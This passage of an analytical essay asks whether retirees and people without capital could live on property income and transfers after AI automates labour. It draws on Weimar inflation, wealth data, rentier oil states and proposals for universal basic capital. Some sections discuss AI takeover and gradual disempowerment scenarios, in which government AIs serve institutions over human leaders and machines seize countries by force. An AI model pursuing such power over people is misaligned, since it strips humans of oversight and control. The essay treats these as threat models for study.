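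If the tax was low, the retiree could sell the land and live well somewhere smaller. But strict Georgists would tax away the whole rental value, and then the plot would sell for very little. AIs' fear of losing their own property next would also do little to protect the retiree, because AIs that put their land to profitable use could pay the tax and would have no reason to see it as an attack on property.

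Inflation can do similar damage, as it did in Germany between 1921 and 1923. The government printed money to cover its deficits, and in 1923 also to support striking workers in the occupied Ruhr. A dollar cost 4.2 marks in 1914, about 65 at the start of 1921 and 4.2 trillion in November 1923. Someone who had lent 10,000 marks on a mortgage before the war, then worth nearly $2,400, was still legally owed 10,000 marks. When Germany introduced a new currency, one new mark replaced a trillion old ones, so the debt was worth a hundred-millionth of a new mark. Nobody had seized the lender's property, but for most of this period the courts let borrowers repay old debts at face value in devalued marks.

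A law of July 1925 restored part of what savers had lost. It generally revalued mortgages at 25 per cent of their original gold value and company bonds at 15 per cent. Holders of government bonds got 2.5 per cent under a separate law, or more if they had owned the bonds since before July 1920. The mortgage lender would therefore get back 2,500 of the 10,000 marks, but generally couldn't demand the principal until 1932.

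The people hit hardest included the *Kleinrentner*, or small rentiers, who had lived on the interest from modest savings. Many were too old to go back to work and ended up on public relief, which broadly fits the robbed-pensioner argument. But the inflation was not a deliberate attempt by the powerful to rob people who were no longer useful. The savers could also sue, organise and vote, which helped them recover some of their losses. Owners with no political leverage might have recovered nothing.

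The losses depended on what people owned. Savers with bonds, mortgages or bank deposits lost nearly everything, at least until 1925. People with farms, factories or shares still owned real assets, and if they had borrowed to buy them, their debts disappeared. Human retirees would probably be safest holding the same kinds of assets as the AIs, because AIs would be reluctant to damage those. Shares in companies that AIs also invest in would probably be safer than government bonds, or than a house on land that AIs would like to use.

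## People without capital and the loss of political leverage

Even perfectly secure property rights would protect only people who own property. Humans own nearly all the world's capital today, as the pensioner reply assumes, but a large part of humanity owns very little of it and would have to live on transfers.

### Who owns the capital

David Beren's *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (2026) reports Federal Reserve figures for the second quarter of 2026, when the top 1 per cent's share was the highest since the series began in 1989. The bottom half of households held 2.3 per cent, mostly in mortgaged homes. Their share had fallen below 1 per cent after the housing crash.

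Financial assets matter more here because a family's own home pays it no income. The top 1 per cent hold 36.5 per cent of financial assets (St. Louis Fed, *Share of Financial Assets Held by the Top 1%*, 2026), while the bottom half hold 2.2 per cent (St. Louis Fed, *Share of Financial Assets Held by the Bottom 50%*, 2026). The bottom half held 1.1 per cent of company shares and mutual funds in early 2026 (St. Louis Fed, *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares*, 2026).

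Fast growth would make even these small holdings worth a good deal. Suppose US income grows tenfold, all of it goes to owners, and each group's share matches its current share of financial assets. The bottom half would receive 2.2 per cent of ten times today's income, or 22 per cent of today's total. Spread over half the households, that is 44 per cent of today's average household income, which many families could live on.

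But many families in the bottom half would get nothing. Beren's *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025* (2026) reports that only 56 per cent of families in the Federal Reserve's latest survey own any stock, even counting funds and retirement accounts. Among the 19 per cent who own shares directly, the median holding is $30,000 and the mean is $524,300, so a few very large portfolios account for most of the value.

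The world as a whole is even more unequal. The World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026* estimates that the richest tenth of people own about three-quarters of all wealth and the poorest half about 2 per cent. "Life after work" offers reassurance about destitution only for rich democracies, which leaves out most of humanity. People without capital in a country with no large AI companies would depend on a government that had little AI income to tax, or on the generosity of foreigners.

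### The case for expecting transfers

Barnett and colleagues expect governments to look after people who own nothing. Their main evidence is that developed countries spent less than a tenth of GDP on social programmes in the early twentieth century and now spend 15 to 35 per cent. As countries grew richer, they gave more to people for whom work is hardest and least useful, such as the elderly, disabled people and parents of young children.

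The essay also argues that the rich couldn't stop redistribution, because campaign spending has only small effects on how people vote, and if the wealthy could coordinate against redistribution, they would have abolished progressive income taxes long ago. This is a fairly good answer to the fear that billionaires will buy elections, but it doesn't explain why everyone else won redistribution in the first place. If they won it partly because governments and employers needed them, social spending would have risen over the past century just as it did, and could still fall once that need disappeared.

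The essay claims that a tenfold rise in GDP, with tax revenue rising in proportion, could fund payments of over $150,000 a year to every US adult. The arithmetic is correct. The federal government took in about $5.2 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year, and the country has roughly 270 million adults. Ten times that revenue is $52 trillion, or about $193,000 per adult. Payments of $150,000 would cost $40.5 trillion and leave $11.5 trillion for everything else, about twice what the government now spends on everything except Social Security. The payments would take about 13 per cent of the enlarged GDP, less than many rich countries now spend on social programmes.

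Raising the revenue would be difficult. More than four-fifths of federal revenue comes from individual income and payroll taxes, mostly on wages, which would collapse under the same essay's forecast. Congress would have to replace most of the tax base with taxes on capital, at a time when the owners of AI companies would be far richer than anyone is now. It could do so, but revenue would not grow tenfold automatically.

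The essay's present-day example is Qatar, where migrants make up roughly 94 per cent of the workforce and only citizens can claim most welfare benefits. Citizens can retire at 50, and the minimum pension is over $5,700 a month. But most of Qatar's public revenue comes from oil and gas, so its citizens don't live mainly on what the migrants produce.

Qatar complicates both sides' arguments. The migrants do nearly all the work but have very little political power, so being needed doesn't guarantee good treatment when an employer can send any one worker home and hire another. The citizens do well although the economy hardly needs their labour, but they belong to the group that runs the state, and they fill its ministries and senior military posts. Since 2014 Qatar has also required young male citizens to do military service. Retired humans would resemble these citizens only if humans still ran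 the government. If AIs did the governing and policing too, humans would receive money from a state they were not part of.

### When a government can do without its citizens

The objection to relying on transfers starts from the leverage that citizens have today because governments need their taxes, work and soldiers. It then runs as follows:

1. AI companies come to supply the revenue, AI systems run the offices, and machines do the policing and fighting.
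2. Citizens then have little left to withhold, while the government can withhold the income they live on.
3. The payments continue only for as long as the people in power want them to, or cannot get rid of them.

Citizens would therefore lose their political leverage. The government would also gain leverage over them, because a protester who loses a basic income has no wage to fall back on.

People could still vote, but Duvenaud told Wiblin that he doubts it would help much. He expects competition from other countries to prevent any winning party from slowing automation, whatever it promised. He also thinks governments tolerate protest today partly because most people have jobs to go to. He argues that if 30 or 40 per cent of the population had nothing else to do, a state that allowed today's kind of civil disobedience would collapse, so governments would restrict it.

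Duvenaud's other worry is that citizens would turn on each other. People who earn their own money lose little when a neighbour earns more, but when people share a fixed pot of basic income, more for one means less for the rest. He compared them to "a bunch of baby birds cheeping". He conceded that they could also campaign together for a larger pot. Today's pensioners already do this quite successfully, but in countries where they can vote and where the government needs their children's work.

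In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides into catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that their scenario includes feedback that makes things worse but none that slows them down, although people who see a threat coming usually organize against it. Such organizing makes a slow, unopposed loss of influence less likely, but it helps future retirees mainly if it happens early, because a general strike loses most of its force once machines run the power stations.

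### What oil states show

Rentier states are the closest existing test of this argument. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 to test whether a country's dependence on oil and mineral exports predicted how democratic it was five years later, after allowing for income and several other differences. Heavy dependence on oil, at the level of Nigeria or Kuwait in 1995, was associated with a score about 1.5 points lower on a 10-point scale of democracy. Farm exports showed no such association.

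Ross considered three explanations for how oil wealth could hinder democracy. First, oil governments can tax lightly and spend generously, which weakens demands for accountability. Second, they can afford larger security forces. Third, oil wealth doesn't move people into the skilled and urban jobs that help them organize. A government living on AI revenue could also tax lightly, spend generously and fund larger security forces, and full automation would remove those jobs altogether.

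Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the finding in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Oil-rich countries may differ from others in ways that Ross couldn't measure, and weak or undemocratic states might come to depend on oil because they failed to develop anything else. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed each of 168 countries over time, with some data going back to 1800. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on resources, and some results pointed towards more democracy.

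Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that Haber and Menaldo's result holds only up to the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies had kept much of the oil money, but a wave of nationalizations gave it to governments. Using the same data, Andersen and Ross found a clear harmful effect from about 1980. If they are right, the danger depends on whether the government itself receives the money, and generous transfers from taxes on AI would require that it does.

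The effect is moderate even in Ross's figures. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remains one, and today's rich democracies may be more like Norway than Kuwait. But Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so Norway's example doesn't show what happens when a government needs neither its citizens' labor nor their taxes.

These studies also measure democracy, not how comfortably people live. Qatar's citizens have little political say but live very well. Equatorial Guinea became one of Africa's richest countries per person after oil was found there, yet a 2006 survey put about three-quarters of its population below the national poverty line. Oil revenue allowed both governments to choose how to treat their people.

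### Why do rich countries support people who don't work?

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, think the argument from lost leverage may be too fatalistic. Nearly every developed country makes large transfers to destitute, disabled and elderly people, whose labour few employers want. They see no law of nature that would prevent these transfers from continuing indefinitely. Rich taxpayers already pay for a legal system that punishes any of them who cheat, and they could keep doing so after automation.

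Whether this is reassuring depends on why the transfers exist. Old people vote in large numbers, and their votes would still count after automation if elections still decided who governs. Workers also have personal reasons to pay for the transfers. Pensions support their parents and, they expect, will later support them, while disability benefits insure them against accidents. But after automation the money would come from the owners of AI companies, a few thousand rich families who have few relatives among the people who would need it and no reason to fear becoming poor themselves.

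Governments also created these programmes partly because workers were useful to them. Otto von Bismarck's government introduced old-age and disability pensions in Germany in 1889, partly to draw industrial workers away from the socialists. The workers who expected to draw these pensions were still useful to the state, even though the pensioners no longer were. Nobody has yet seen a welfare state in which the recipients, their families and their neighbours have all stopped working. Existing support for people who don't work therefore shows that societies can be generous to a minority, but it is much weaker evidence of what they would do if nobody worked.

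Supporting people without capital would cost little relative to a much larger economy, but Duvenaud worries that others might come to resent even a small cost. He imagines 10 or 100 humans living on an acre of land whose energy could run millions of virtual beings that seem more deserving, and the rest of society eventually regarding the humans as criminally decadent. This would probably take a very long time, and it would require both scarce resources and a large change in values.

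### Owning without controlling

Even people with plenty of capital may not escape this problem. The pensioner reply's fifth premise is that owners control what firms and governments do, but owners control firms only loosely even now. Someone with a pension fund rarely knows which companies it holds, and the fund's manager usually casts the votes. Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst estimated in *The Specter of the Giant Three* (2019) that three fund managers cast about a quarter of the votes at the companies in the S&P 500 index. Founders can also keep control with a minority of the shares. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, has a majority of the votes at Meta with well under a fifth of its shares.

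Shareholders still receive their dividends, so weak control need not make anyone poor. Kulveit uses the British king to illustrate what might happen to control after that. Officials collect taxes in the king's name, but he cannot direct how the money is used. In the discussion of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit argued that people at the top of large institutions often serve the institution more than they command it. He expects a government's AIs to serve the government as an institution, leaving its human leaders to approve whatever the AIs decide.

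Davidson asked why those leaders wouldn't notice and change the AIs' goals. He thinks a few dozen people control the main governments and AI companies, and that a group this small should be able to coordinate. If AI systems are aligned, meaning that they reliably do what these people want, he thinks the systems would also warn them that they were about to lose power. He therefore guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power among a few humans, or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

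One of the paper's co-authors replied that leaders might knowingly accept a bad bargain. A ruler could choose to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and then let the AI do as it pleased, and rivals would face pressure to make the same deal. But these rulers would be giving up control late and on comfortable terms, which doesn't show that they would lose it while they still wanted it. Davidson's forecast for the people at the top therefore seems more likely.

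His forecast offers little comfort to people without capital. He agrees that states would have less reason to serve their citizens, and that markets could concentrate power without a coup. A retiree with no leverage would then depend on a few powerful people instead of on machines. Human rulers would probably have more sympathy for other humans than machines would, but many past rulers have let their subjects starve.

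The commenter who objected that kings lost their power through violence added that later British monarchs gave way peacefully because they feared the same fate. If AI followed this pattern, machines would seize some countries by force and other countries would then surrender, which is much closer to an ordinary AI takeover than to gradual disempowerment.

Charles I's reign also supports the argument about leverage. He ruled without Parliament for eleven years and recalled it in 1640 because he needed money for a war against the Scots. Parliament used that need to force concessions from him, and later raised an army. A king with his own AI revenue and robot soldiers would not have had to recall Parliament. So although the history of the monarchy shows how subjects once gained power, it is a poor guide to how future rulers might lose theirs.

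### Giving citizens control of capital

Trammell and Ho rank policies for sharing the wealth by how much control each gives people over the capital that produces it, from least to most. The right-hand column, which is not theirs, gives an obvious way each policy could fail.

| Policy | What citizens control | How the income could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Nothing | The rich stop giving |
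| Universal basic income | Votes for the politicians who set the payments | The government cuts them |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Votes for the politicians who manage the state's shares | The government keeps the dividends |
| Universal basic capital | Their own shares, possibly with voting rights | The government taxes or seizes the shares |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Devices that can shut down some of the machines | The government disables the devices |

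Alaska shows how the third policy can fail. Its oil fund pays every resident a yearly dividend. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for it, cutting the payment from roughly $2,050 to $1,022, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto in 2017. But a sovereign wealth fund has one advantage over a tax-funded basic income, because a state that owns shares in a company keeps receiving dividends even if the company moves abroad, where the state might not be able to tax it.

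Universal basic capital goes further by giving people the shares themselves. The United States has started a tiny version. Under a 2025 law, the government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each child born from 2025 to 2028. At a real return of 7 per cent a year, the deposit would grow to about $3,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday, which is far too little to live on.

Trammell and Ho also give several reasons for the state to hand out capital instead of giving people cash to buy their own. People used to living on wages might save too little or invest badly. Widely spread ownership could protect everyone, including people who would rather spend the cash, from a few very powerful owners. A large fund might also have access to private investments that small savers cannot buy.

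People who are given capital may not keep it. In 1992, Russia gave nearly every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies, and many people soon sold theirs cheaply to buyers who built up large stakes. A universal basic capital scheme would therefore probably need to restrict both selling the shares and borrowing against them.

The kill switch is meant to replace the strike. Owners could stop production by turning off their machines, as workers can now by staying at home. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea may sound cartoonish and that devices for destroying critical infrastructure would carry immense risks. They include it mainly to show how far control could go. One person's switch would give very little leverage, just as one worker's strike does. If a tenth of citizens acted together, they could shut down a tenth of the equipment, but they would have to organize, and a government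 with loyal machines could try to stop them. Still, the kill switch is the only one of these policies that gives people something to withhold without needing the state to enforce it.

Davidson's rough notes suggest a simpler form of universal basic capital. The state would tax AI, give everyone some of the money, and require them by law to invest it. People could draw only the returns each year. He hopes this would keep supporting them without the state having to redistribute every year. This is an improvement on a basic income because a hostile government would have to repeal a law and take people's assets to end it, while a basic income might shrink just because nobody raised it.

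However, the rule needs a legal requirement that people reinvest part of their returns. If they spend their entire return, their capital never grows, and their share of the economy halves each time the economy doubles. After ten doublings they would have less than a thousandth of the share they started with, and the same income as before. That income would still be enough if prices stayed low, but with so small a share they would be at serious risk if land or energy became expensive. The first payment would therefore need to be large enough for people to live on the returns they don't reinvest.
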